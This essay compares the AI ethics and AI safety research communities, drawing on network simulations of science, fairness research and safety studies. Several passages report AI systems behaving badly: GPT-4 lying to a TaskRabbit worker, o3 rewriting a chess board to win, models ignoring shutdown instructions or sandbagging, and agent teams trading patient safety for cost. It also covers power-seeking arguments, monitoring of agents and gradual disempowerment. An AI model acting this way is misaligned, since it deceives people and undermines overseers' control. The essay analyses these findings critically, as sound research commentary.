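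Zollman then simulated larger groups, running each arrangement 10,000 times. The simulated researchers started with random opinions and heard only from those they were linked to. In one arrangement they formed a ring and each heard from two neighbours, and in another everyone heard from everyone. Researchers in the ring were more likely to settle on the better treatment, but took longer. Zollman also tried every possible network of three to six people, and those with fewer links were generally more reliable. In a sparse network, a run of unlucky results misleads a few people while others keep testing.

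This is only a weak defence of separate research communities. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulation with a much wider range of settings. Zollman had given the treatments success rates of 0.5 and 0.501, which are extremely hard to tell apart. With ten researchers who each run 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage is less than two percentage points when the better treatment's rate is 0.51, and it is gone at 0.525. In a group of 100 with Zollman's success rates, the ring always found the better treatment, and the fully connected group found it 99.12% of the time. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully connected group.

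Less communication helps mainly when there are few researchers, little data and almost no difference between the theories. Even then, a community can keep a theory under study in other ways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a fully connected group outperforms a sparse one if its members are merely cautious about abandoning the theory they are working on. But according to the abstract of *How should we promote transient diversity in science?*, the mechanisms that preserve diversity can also stop a community from agreeing quickly on a successful theory.

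A ring is also still connected, so a good result eventually reaches everyone in it. If two groups never hear from each other, either can settle on the wrong answer with nobody to correct it, and Zollman explicitly advised against cutting a network in two. Zollman later found that limited information and extreme starting opinions each help preserve rival theories, but that "both together make the diversity too stable" (quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*). Both conditions may well hold for AI ethics and AI safety researchers.

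Researchers dispute how far any of this applies to actual science. *What Is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models* argues against treating such simulations as informative about real research until they have passed robustness tests. I would put no weight on the percentages, but Zollman's model is still a good reason not to assume that more contact always helps. *Social network structure and the achievement of consensus* (Zollman, 2012) reaches the same conclusion.

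### Sharing evidence and believing it

Groups that communicate can still hold opposed theories. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, simulated sixteen researchers choosing between the phlogiston and oxygen theories of combustion. Eight saw only how much gas a burning substance takes up, and eight saw only how its mass changes. The two theories start with the same prediction about gas and opposite predictions about mass. When the researchers told each other only what each theory predicts, the gas observers came to favour phlogiston and the mass observers oxygen. When they also told each other how strongly they favoured each theory, both groups chose oxygen, which was correct in the simulated world. Researchers may therefore need to know how well the other side's evidence supports its theory, as well as what the other side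 predicts.

The researchers in that simulation fully trust one another's reports. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) drops this assumption. As in Zollman's model, people choose between an established option A and a new option B, which is in fact better. Everyone hears every result, but people doubt evidence from those whose beliefs differ from their own.

Suppose Ian tells Jill about some evidence $E$ for the hypothesis $H$ that B is better, and Jill isn't sure that he really observed it. She takes the belief she would hold if $E$ were certain and the belief she would hold if $E$ were certainly false, and weights them by her confidence in the report:

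$$P_f(H)=P_i(H\mid E)\,P_f(E)+P_i(H\mid \neg E)\,P_f(\neg E)$$

The subscripts $i$ and $f$ stand for initial and final. Jill's confidence in the report depends on $d$, the distance between her credence in $H$ and Ian's, and on a mistrust multiplier $m$:

$$P_f(E)=1-\min(1,\,d\,m)\,\bigl(1-P_i(E)\bigr)$$

If Jill and Ian agree exactly, $d=0$ and she treats his evidence as certain. Once $dm$ reaches 1, she thinks $E$ is as likely as she did before Ian spoke, so she learns nothing from him. O'Connor and Weatherall also tried a version without the cap on $dm$, in which $P_f(E)$ can fall to zero. Jill may then distrust Ian so much that his evidence for B lowers her opinion of B.

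Let Jill's credence be 0.2 and Ian's 0.8, so that $d=0.6$. Ian reports a successful trial, which was 60% likely if B is better and 40% likely if it is worse. Jill's initial probability for the success is $0.2\times0.6+0.8\times0.4=0.44$. If she were certain of it, her credence in $H$ would rise to $0.12/0.44\approx0.273$. If she were certain that the trial had failed, it would fall to $0.08/0.56\approx0.143$. Her actual response depends on $m$:

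| Mistrust multiplier | $dm$ | Jill's confidence in the report | Jill's new credence in $H$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (full trust) | 0 | 1 | 0.273 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.664 | 0.229 |
| 2, with the cap | 1.2, capped at 1 | 0.44 | 0.200 |
| 2, without the cap | 1.2 | 0.328 | 0.185 |

Jill moves $1-dm$ times as far as she would if she trusted Ian completely. (Without the cap, this holds until $P_f(E)$ reaches zero.) With $m=1$ she moves 40% as far. With $m=2$ she stays put if the cap applies, and otherwise moves 20% as far in the wrong direction.

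Mistrust can also reinforce itself. In one of O'Connor and Weatherall's examples, two people start with credences of 0.6 and 0.3 in a true claim. The first runs ten trials, gets seven successes and moves to 0.88, while the second, who only partly trusts those results, moves to 0.45. Both are closer to the truth, but the gap between them has grown from 0.3 to 0.43, so the second will trust the first's next results even less. With $m=2$, which reproduces these figures, the second person moved 40% as far as they would have with full trust, and will move only about 14% as far next time.

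Across all the settings O'Connor and Weatherall tried with the cap, half of the simulations ended in permanent polarisation, 40% in agreement on the better option and 10% in agreement on the worse one. They warn that these shares depend on the settings. Without mistrust, every simulation ended in agreement. With $m=1$, permanent polarisation was impossible, but agreement took two or three times as long as with full trust. More mistrust also left more people with the false belief. People who favour A don't test B, so the only evidence that could change their minds comes from people they don't believe.

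Everyone in these simulations receives all the evidence, so the polarisation comes entirely from discounting it. If AI ethics and AI safety researchers dismiss each other's work, introducing them to one another won't be enough.

O'Connor and Weatherall had Lyme disease in mind. Some doctors believe that the infection can persist after a short course of antibiotics and that long courses help, while most disagree. Both sides treat patients and read the same articles, but the majority think their opponents are quacks, and the minority think theirs are swayed by industry.

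Distrust is sometimes right. In 1954 the heads of the big American tobacco firms set up a research committee that selectively shared misleading results about smoking. O'Connor and Weatherall cite a model by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner in which scientists do better if they can learn to ignore a biased colleague. To decide whom to doubt, they suggest looking for sources whose data persistently differ from most other people's. This is harder than checking whether someone agrees with you, but it need not rule out an honest opponent. They also suggest asking a neutral group to review the evidence, since each side may trust people with views closer to its own.

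Social pressure can have a similar effect. In *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, a 2018 modelling paper, people who want to act like their neighbours are less likely to choose the better option, and cliquish networks can stay polarised. This fits Bristow and colleagues' worry about researchers who agree with the other side but keep quiet.

### Errors that a whole group shares

Suppose ten researchers each estimate how many serious accidents a certain kind of AI system will cause next year. Each estimate has an error with variance $s^2$. The errors of any two researchers have correlation $r$, because they read the same papers and talk to the same people. The variance of the average of $n$ such estimates is

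$$s^2\left(r+\frac{1-r}{n}\right)$$

If ten researchers make independent errors, averaging their judgments reduces the variance from $s^2$ to $0.1s^2$. When the correlation between any two researchers' errors is $r=0.5$, the variance only falls to $0.55s^2$, which is higher than the $0.5s^2$ from averaging two independent researchers. Adding ten more people from the same group only lowers it to $0.525s^2$.

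Now suppose a second group of ten has errors that are equally correlated with one another but independent of the first group's. Averaging the two groups' results gives a variance of $0.275s^2$, half that of either group alone. Separation can therefore be useful, because it helps keep the errors independent. But the gain appears only when someone pools the results. If each group dismisses the other's results, the variance for each stays at $0.55s^2$. And if the groups mix so thoroughly that any two of the twenty people have errors with a correlation of 0.5, the variance of their combined average is $0.525s^2$, almost the same as for one group alone.

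Real groups are unlikely to be fully independent. If the correlation between members of different groups is 0.25, the pooled variance is $0.4s^2$, so the gain is smaller but still large.

Averaging the two groups' estimates improves on the first group's own estimate unless the second group is a good deal worse. If the second group's errors are independent of the first's and average out to zero, a plain average helps as long as the second group's variance is less than three times as large. If the second group has the same variance but is consistently wrong in one direction, averaging still reduces the expected squared error until that bias exceeds about $1.05s$. Giving the weaker group less weight would extend these limits.

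All of this requires two estimates of the same thing. Averaging the error rate of a hiring tool with the probability of human extinction would be meaningless. The calculation therefore applies most directly to the risks that both communities study, such as malicious use and failures on unfamiliar data.

A group has trouble seeing errors its members share, because their agreement looks like confirmation. Louis and Dubova (2026), in *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, ran 2,301 simulations of scientists who could judge theories only against data they or their colleagues had collected. A theory could look good because they had mostly tested it where it happened to fit. The scientists consistently overrated their theories, more so when they preferred to copy the ones that seemed most successful. They discarded bad theories efficiently but explored fewer alternatives and missed better ones.

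Some evidence comes from biomedical research, where *Social Centralization and Semantic Collapse* (2020) reports that centralised communities were more likely to publish claims that agreed with their own earlier work, and that their claims were less likely to replicate. Centralisation differs from separation from another field, but either can leave a community with fewer independent checks.

### Four costs to look for

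These arguments suggest four kinds of epistemic cost that the separation between AI ethics and AI safety might have had:

- Unshared evidence. One community has data or an argument that bears on the other's question, and the other doesn't know about it. A missing citation doesn't establish this. The evidence must have been available at the time, and it must have been able to change a conclusion or the design of a study.
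- Unanswered criticism. Someone makes an objection that appeals to a standard the other community accepts, and nobody there replies or changes anything. A reasoned rejection counts as a reply.
- Duplicated work. Both communities solve the same problem, perhaps under different names, because neither knew about the other's solution. Deliberate replication is valuable, so this is a cost only if the second team would otherwise have done something more useful.
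- Discounted testimony. Researchers know about the other community's evidence but dismiss it. The clearest sign would be that they accept the same kind of evidence, of the same quality, when it comes from their own side.

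## What did AI safety researchers fail to learn from fairness and accountability scholars?

By 2019, fairness researchers had worked out why testing a model by itself can't show whether using it will do good or harm. Their argument also applies to AI safety, where researchers test models and draw conclusions about what will happen when people use them. If safety researchers missed the argument, or had to work it out again years later, the separation between the communities held back their understanding.

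### Five abstraction traps

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) criticized their own field in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. Computer scientists learn to treat a system as a box with inputs and outputs and to ignore whatever surrounds it. Researchers on fair machine learning had kept this habit, picking a mathematical definition of fairness and adjusting a model until it fitted. But people want the decision to jail or hire someone to be fair, and that decision depends on what judges and managers do with the model's output. A model whose output meets the definition can still lead to unfair decisions.

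Selbst and colleagues described five "traps" that come from ignoring the setting in which a system is used. Their main example is the risk score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant released before trial will miss a court date.

The framing trap is leaving out part of the system that produces the outcome. A judge receives the score as a recommendation and may not follow it. Suppose a tool recommends jail for 30% of defendants in each of two groups. The judge accepts all of these recommendations but also jails some of the people the tool would release, 10% of them in one group and 20% in the other. The judge then jails 37% of the first group and 44% of the second, even though the tool recommended jail at the same rate for both.

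Designers fall into the portability trap when they reuse a tool in a setting it doesn't suit. Programmers value code that works anywhere, but even two courts in the same country may have different problems with fairness.

The formalism trap is the mistake of treating a formula as the full meaning of a social concept. Journalists at ProPublica showed that the COMPAS risk score had unequal error rates for different groups. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that it was equally accurate for each group. These claims can both be true. Suppose police later rearrest 50 of 100 people in group A and 20 of 100 in group B. A tool labels 50 people in group A and 20 in group B as high-risk, and in both groups police rearrest 70% of the people with that label. The label is equally reliable for both groups, but among people whom police don't rearrest, the tool has wrongly labelled 15 of 50 in group A (30%)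 and 6 of 80 in group B (7.5%). A court can't use mathematics to decide which kind of equality matters more. Whether an act is legal can also depend on the reason for it, not just the outcome. An employer who fires someone because of their race breaks the law, but may be free to fire the same person for another reason.

The ripple effect trap is overlooking how a tool changes the people who use it. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous. Using scores in sentencing may also lead them to care more about keeping dangerous people locked up and less about rehabilitation, because the scores measure only how dangerous someone is.

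Finally, the solutionism trap is assuming that the answer must involve technology. If defendants miss court mainly because they are poor, predicting more accurately who will do so may not be what they or the court need.

The framing trap easily carries over to AI safety. Suppose a program monitors an AI agent and flags 95% of its harmful actions, but staff review only a fifth of the flags in time to intervene, so they stop 19% of the harmful actions. Improving the monitor to flag 99% would raise that figure to 19.8%, while reviewing two fifths of the original flags in time would raise it to 38%. A researcher who tests only the monitor would work on improving it, even though improving staff review would stop more harmful actions.

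The argument is that tests of the model are not enough, but the model still matters. Staff can't act on a flag that the monitor never raises, and a biased risk score can make a biased judge worse.

### A death in Tempe

Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, applied this kind of thinking to AI safety's own agenda. They took three problems from the 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues and looked for real cases of each. One was safe exploration, the problem of the robot with the wet mop, in which a system must learn by trial and error without doing damage. Their real case was companies testing self-driving cars on public roads.

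On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was crossing the road away from a crosswalk. The software did not identify her, and the human operator, who was there to take over in such a case, had been looking at a phone. Safety researchers call this problem "absent supervision", and an obvious remedy is to have someone supervise the operator. Uber's managers could already review what operators had done during a drive, but they rarely did. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes in the United States, faulted the company's "inadequate safety culture".

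Raji and Dobbe describe a similar case, in which a Tesla driver using Autopilot died in Florida in 2016. Safety researchers study "safe interruptibility", meaning that a person can always stop the machine. The driver could have stopped the car, but had come to rely on Autopilot and wasn't ready to act.

The woman in Tempe would probably have lived if the car had recognised her, so the case supports adding to the technical agenda rather than abandoning it. Raji and Dobbe also picked their cases to illustrate their argument, and three or four chosen cases can't show how often organisations are to blame. But the crashes do show that a company can have a working safeguard and not use it. The investigators published these findings by 2019. If safety researchers overlooked them, they missed a chance to change how they studied human oversight, for example by testing whether tired or bored people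 use the controls they have.

It's harder to say that nobody told the safety community. The paper appeared in 2024, but its newest references date from 2020, and others had made the argument in the meantime. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) asked researchers on AI safety, fair machine learning and semi-autonomous machines to consider the abstraction traps when formulating problems. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which Dobbe co-wrote, criticized proposals for technical safety for neglecting the gap between what society needs and what technology can support. One of its authors was at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, a well-known AI safety group, so the argument had reached at least one safety institution by 2021. Dobbe was still making it in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the *International AI Safety Report*.

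### Who decides what counts as safe?

Raji and Dobbe also object that Amodei and colleagues judge accidents by the designer's intentions. Designers sometimes harm people knowingly, because whoever controls a system also chooses its priorities. Their example is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations. Netflix cancelled the contest in 2010 after a class action accused it of exposing subscribers' private viewing records. Subscribers could sue because American law protects video records unusually well. People who worry about screen addiction have no such law, and Raji and Dobbe say that companies have given them little attention.

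Lazar and Nelson (2023) raised the question of power directly with the AI safety community in *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science*. They observed that large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that deal with harms from current systems. They called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and wanted a sociotechnical one.

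This criticism goes beyond the claim that model tests are incomplete. Even if researchers solved every problem on the 2016 list and an AI system did exactly what its owner wanted, the owner might then have more power over everyone else than before. We can't tell whether that is safe without knowing who chose the system's values, who controls it and who can contest its decisions. Stanford Ethics in Society, reporting on a workshop that Lazar co-organised, compared the rules that guide a model's training with a country's constitution. Citizens can contest a constitution through lawsuits or civil disobedience, but nobody has settled what the equivalent would be for a model's rules.

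A safety researcher could fairly reply that some of this is too general to act on. An engineer can't work out what to build or measure from a call for a sociotechnical approach. Raji and Dobbe want affected communities to have meaningful ways to dissent, but don't explain who counts as affected or what a developer should do when two communities disagree. But Selbst and colleagues gave a usable rule. They accepted that a study can't include everything and advised researchers to include at least one technical part and one social part. For the monitor above, that means testing the program together with the staff who read its flags. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* went further and suggested research areas for extending safety work in this direction.

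The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini think part of the trouble is how the AI safety community sees itself. In *What Is AI Safety?* they point out that people in the field have treated bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal compared with the alignment of advanced systems or the robustness of models to attack. They would rather define AI safety as the effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, and judge each piece of work on its merits. A researcher could still decide that a small chance of catastrophe matters more than a common but minor unfairness, but would have to argue for it rather than just say that unfairness belongs to another field.

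Two problems with enormously different stakes can have the same cause, such as a badly chosen proxy for what people want, and a researcher who files one of them under "ethics" may not learn from it. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* quotes the investor Mike Solana, who thinks the wider definition confuses the survival of civilisation with complaints about who appears in AI-generated pictures. But the wider definition is not a recent invention by activists. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, notes that the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* treated discrimination as a safety matter, and traces this view to conventional safety science.

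### Losing power slowly

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), a paper by AI safety researchers, puts power at the centre of its account of existential risk. It argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if no AI system ever tries to seize control.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because they need people. Around 60% of American GDP pays for labour, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. A government that lives on workers' taxes has a reason to educate them. A ruler who needs soldiers has to avoid orders that they would refuse. If AI systems did the work, generated the tax revenue and staffed the security forces, these reasons would disappear. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which live on oil revenue and have less need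 to listen to their citizens.

The obvious remedies may also backfire. If the state supports people who have lost their wages, it gains power over them just when it no longer needs them. And a company or country that refuses to replace people with AI may lose out to competitors that do replace them.

Also in 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought published *AI-Enabled Coups*, which warns that a small group could seize power if AI systems replaced the many people whose cooperation a coup now requires.

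Kulveit and colleagues mostly did not draw on the work of AI ethics researchers, who had been writing about power for years. Their bibliography of about 70 entries includes no FAccT papers, and its only AIES paper is about superintelligence and corporate capitalism. It does not include Selbst and colleagues, Raji and Dobbe, or Lazar and Nelson. They cite a few critical scholars on narrower points: Gillespie on algorithms and media, and Hildebrandt and Teo on how AI could make the law harder for people to use. They also cite Atoosa Kasirzadeh's paper on existential risk that accumulates gradually.

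But the bibliography of *Gradual Disempowerment* also shows that safety researchers didn't come late to the subject. Bostrom wrote in 2002 about a slow erosion of human values that would end in catastrophe. In 2020, Andrew Critch and David Krueger, who also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, called for research on the side effects of many AI systems interacting. Kulveit and colleagues drew directly on political science and sociology for the behaviour of states and officials, including Charles Tilly's work on how states formed and Michael Lipsky's on the discretion of junior officials. They seem to have reached the subject of power independently.

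The two communities described the same mechanism in 2019. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, warned that machine learning would make people better at getting what they can measure, and that this could cause a "slow-rolling catastrophe". Selbst and colleagues worried that scores used in courts could crowd out the purposes of punishment that nobody measures. Neither could easily have learned this from the other, so it is better described as duplicated work than as late learning.

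Closer reading of fairness research would still have helped in at least two places. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions stay tied to human values because officials use their own judgment, and that AI could remove this safeguard. Fairness scholars had evidence from courts that had introduced algorithms. Selbst and colleagues cite studies in which judges did not consistently follow risk scores, and some judges may resist a private company's influence over their work. This evidence complicates the idea that officials will steadily hand decisions over to AI, and it suggests courts as a place to check whether they do.

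The other missed lesson is about measurement. Kulveit and colleagues propose to track human influence with figures such as labour's share of GDP, AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. None of the measures they list separates one group of people from another. Suppose a group that earns 5% of all wages lost every job. Labour's share would fall from 60% of GDP to 57%, which might look like an ordinary fluctuation even though that group had lost most of its economic power. In 2018, Buolamwini and Gebru found the same problem with overall accuracy figures. Kulveit and colleagues do give examples of societies oppressing particular groups, and they say they are not judging whether present institutions are just. But if some people lose influence long before others, their loss would be an early warning, which matters even to someone who cares only about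 the fate of humanity as a whole.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions another assumption in scenarios of this kind, that technological progress will continue uninterrupted. Selbst and colleagues had drawn on histories of technology in which a design won because powerful companies had an interest in it. Kulveit and colleagues cite Allan Dafoe's work on whether technology follows its own path. He argues that economic and military competition leaves societies little choice, which supports their view. The history of particular technologies might have given them more examples of people who did have a choice.

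### Measuring "scheming"

Social scientists say a test has "construct validity" if it measures what its name suggests. Fairness scholars had a strong reason to ask about this, since the dispute over COMPAS was about what a number called "fairness" should measure. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach's 2021 paper *Measurement and Fairness* is about construct validity.

Four years later, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, found that safety research on "scheming" had neglected it. An AI system schemes when it covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers don't want. Summerfield and colleagues work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and say they want better methods because they take the risk seriously.

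They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. The researchers collected such moments without asking how often they would happen by chance. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He had hoped to prove that Nim could use language, but the recordings showed that the trainers were unintentionally prompting the signs. Nim's longest "sentence", 16 signs long, was a string of repeated requests for an orange. Funders withdrew after Terrace published his findings.

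Summerfield and colleagues found similar weaknesses in scheming research, including a reliance on anecdotes. In one widely repeated story, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep out bots, and lied about why it needed help. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

Some AI safety experiments also lacked controls. In one study, researchers told a model to answer dangerous questions wrongly, and it did. They took this as a warning about "sandbagging", in which a model hides its abilities, but a model that simply follows instructions would do the same. In other experiments, researchers told a model to finish a task at all costs and also to shut down, and sometimes it kept working. Summerfield and colleagues suggest also giving the model an equally contradictory pair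 of instructions about which dessert to recommend. If it disobeyed the second instruction 10% of the time in both cases, the result would reflect confusion about conflicting instructions. If it disobeyed 10% of the time about shutdown but 1% about dessert, researchers would have to explain what was special about shutdown.

They accept some results, such as the finding that OpenAI's o3 model often cheated at chess by trying to rewrite the board, which it did in 74% of games. But they object to the study's wider definition of cheating, which also counted unexpected moves that might just have been bad ones. All of this research was published by July 2025, so it doesn't show what later models do.

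Safety researchers could also have learned about controls from psychology, as Summerfield and colleagues did. But fairness scholars were close by, often studied the same kind of system, and had no stake in finding that models scheme. Summerfield and colleagues note that a small, tight-knit group of overlapping authors wrote most of the scheming papers, so these authors may share errors without noticing. Summerfield and colleagues also think that selective reporting affects research on sociotechnical risks, so AI ethics researchers can't claim to be free of it.

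### Teams of AI agents

Developers increasingly have AI agents work in teams, and a team can fail in ways that no member would alone. Sociologists have long known this about people, but safety researchers began studying it in AI agents only fairly recently. In 2026 Shen, Zhu and colleagues wrote that the vast majority of AI safety research had studied single agents.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, built on that work and asked why teams behave less safely. In one experiment, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment costs $4,000, discharge costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The agents had a safety goal, to catch at least 95% of cases, and a business goal, to spend at most $1,000 per patient on average. They couldn't meet both, because 28 of the 100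 test patients had sepsis, and even a program that treated only the 27 needed to meet the safety goal would cost $1,445 per patient.

A single agent leaned towards safety, but a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model, often didn't. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the experiment, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 and 1 for the other two models.

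Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often than single agents. Across the models, the single agent's advantage averaged 24 points. When the researchers controlled for these behaviours in a regression, the advantage fell to 4 points, so the behaviours statistically explained 84% of it.

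That figure needs some caution because the researchers didn't assign agents at random to test or not test, so whatever made a team careless about testing may also have made it careless in other ways. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its judgments, although it had to support every positive finding with a quotation. The explanation worked less well in a second experiment, in which agents built a news recommender and had to choose between popular articles and accurate ones. The three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap in that experiment for only one of the five models. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, 3 points, so its result on one task didn't predict its result on the other.

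To close the gap, Srinivasan and colleagues had agents review each other's work, asked reviewers to look specifically for safety problems, and gave the team a group chat. None of these worked reliably. The best remedy was to write down the safety requirements and make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with the authority to change any part of it. This fits what happened at Uber, where managers could have checked on the operators but rarely did.

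Srinivasan and colleagues took the idea from outside AI. They cite John Darley and Bibb Latané's 1968 experiments on bystanders who fail to help in an emergency, and Diane Vaughan's 1996 study of how NASA came to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. They cite no fairness scholarship. Safety researchers can evidently learn from social science without going through AI ethics researchers. The delay probably did little harm here, because teams of capable language-model agents have existed for only a few years.

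The experiments are also narrower than sociotechnical critics call for. The "organisation" contained only copies of one model, with no patients, doctors or hospital managers. Srinivasan and colleagues counted a team as safe when it made the same trade-offs as a single agent, whose choices the developer's training had shaped. In a third experiment, agents wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients such as predatory lenders. The researchers scored these proposals partly on how well they followed Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic's model should behave. This is a sensible way to test whether a team follows its developer's rules, but it can't show whether the borrowers would have accepted those rules, and nobody in the experiment could object on their behalf.

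## What did AI ethics researchers fail to learn from arguments about capability?

Fairness scholars showed that a system can do harm even when the model inside it passes every test. AI safety researchers argued that a system can also do harm because it is good at its task. An audit like *Gender Shades* checks whether a product serves some people badly, so it would find nothing wrong with a program that serves all its users equally well by breaking into a stranger's computer.

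### The argument, premise by premise

According to the risk-from-capability argument, some dangers arise because a system is good at pursuing goals, regardless of its biases or its owner's intentions. The argument starts from the premise that a system pursues what people specified, or what its training rewarded, which may differ from what they meant. How much it differs in a particular system is an empirical question. AI ethics researchers had little to learn from this premise, because Selbst and colleagues had already warned in 2019 about formulas that stand in for fairness.

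The next premise is instrumental convergence, the idea that the same intermediate steps, such as keeping resources and options, help with many different goals. In a 2025 survey of AI experts, most had never heard of the term. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, gave the example of a chess-playing robot in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Its designers want it only to win games, but it can't win if someone switches it off, and more computing power would help it win. Omohundro expected sufficiently advanced systems to protect themselves and gather resources unless their designers explicitly counteracted this. Bostrom generalised the claim in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), arguing that staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, reasoning better and having more resources would help with almost any final goal.

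A simple count shows why one might expect this. Suppose a system can stop, which leads to one outcome, or carry on, which lets it reach any of $n$ others. If every ranking of these outcomes is equally likely, the probability that its favourite requires carrying on is

$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

Suppose an AI system ranks ten outcomes at random, and being shut down leads to one of them while staying on lets it choose among the other nine. There is a 90% chance that its top-ranked outcome requires staying on. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a much more general result of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). The result is mathematical, but whether it describes a trained model is an empirical question, because developers don't pick goals at random. They can reward a model for stopping when told to, and a model that only has to answer one question has little use for extra options.

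Forbidden methods are more useful to a system when its task is harder. Suppose the permitted method succeeds with probability $q$ and, when it fails, a forbidden method succeeds with probability $r$. Being willing to use the forbidden method adds $(1-q)r$ to the system's chance of success. With $r=0.2$, that is one percentage point on an easy task ($q=0.95$) and 19 points on a hard one ($q=0.05$). If the argument is right, systems should misbehave mostly on hard tasks, and researchers can check whether they do.

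The last premise is that competence makes errors harder to correct. If an unwanted plan has ten steps that must all work, a system that succeeds at each step half the time completes the plan about once in a thousand attempts. At 90% per step it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time, even if it is no more inclined to try. A competent system may also hide its mistakes or find routes that nobody thought to block. Whether this premise holds is an entirely empirical question, since the people defending against such plans may get better too.

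Someone can accept all of this and still doubt that it leads to catastrophe. For a catastrophe to happen, a system would also need access to something that can do enormous damage, and everyone who could stop it would have to fail.

The argument doesn't depend on understanding. A chess program can beat a grandmaster without knowing what a king is, so even proof that language models understand nothing would not weaken the argument.

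### What the "stochastic parrots" paper claimed

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues asked whether language models had become too big. The largest model they listed had 1.57 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, compared with 340 million for a leading model of 2019. Most of the paper is about cost, data and bias.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" cited an estimate that training one translation model, including an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. An average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. The paper asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives, who may lose their islands to the sea, to bear the environmental harm from large language models when nobody was building such models in their language.

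Bender and colleagues argued that a huge collection of text need not be diverse. The developers of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gathered its training text by following links from Reddit, where 67% of American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Filtering can make a collection even less diverse. One large dataset left out every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them about sex, and so would also have lost pages written by and for gay and transgender people. Bender and colleagues recommended that developers collect only as much data as they can document.

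None of these warnings depends on what the models understand, and greater capability doesn't refute them. One of their warnings even gets stronger with scale, since they cited research in which larger models were more likely than smaller ones to reveal personal information from their training data.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" separately argues that language pairs form with meaning, and that a model trained only on text sees only the form. It says that "no actual language understanding is taking place" when models do well on comprehension tests. As evidence, it cites studies in which researchers removed accidental clues from the test questions and found that the models had been relying on them. Its best-known description of a language model is a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" without reference to meaning. Text from such a system seems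 coherent because readers supply the meaning themselves.

Bender and colleagues also wrote that language models succeed only at tasks that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form, and they doubted that ever larger models would bring researchers closer to general language understanding. If they meant that such models would never manage certain hard intellectual tasks, they were making a testable prediction. If they were writing only about the nature of meaning, their claim set no limit on performance, and nobody can use it to rule out dangers that come from performance.

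In fairness, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" was not describing the systems of 2026. It defined a language model as a system trained to predict text, and developers now also train models by rewarding them for completing tasks. But the argument about risk from capability had always been about systems trained to reach goals. A reader who took "parrot" as a description of where the technology was heading would have been badly prepared for this change in training.

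In "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", nearly all the harms from generated text happen through a reader, who meets a stereotype, believes a false translation or joins an extremist group because its message board looks busy. None comes from a system that takes actions of its own to finish a job. This was reasonable as a description of 2021, when language models mostly produced text. But Bender and colleagues also recommended "pre-mortems", in which a team imagines that a project has failed and works out how. Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives", published 13 years earlier, would have been good material for one.

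"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" anticipated part of what followed. It called work on synthetic human behaviour "a bright line in ethical AI development", because software that convincingly imitates people could cause extreme harm. In 2026, a model invented several people to deceive a real person.

### *The AI Con*

Bender repeated and extended these arguments in *The AI Con* (2025), written with Alex Hanna, a sociologist at DAIR. Much of the book is about work and public services. Bender and Hanna argue that employers use talk of intelligent machines to justify replacing people with inferior automation, and that companies build their products on the unpaid work of writers and artists and the badly paid work of people who label data. They also argue that "AI" is a marketing term for a collection of unrelated technologies. They suggest that anyone offered such a product should ask what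 is being automated and how anyone knows that it works, which are good questions about any system, however capable.

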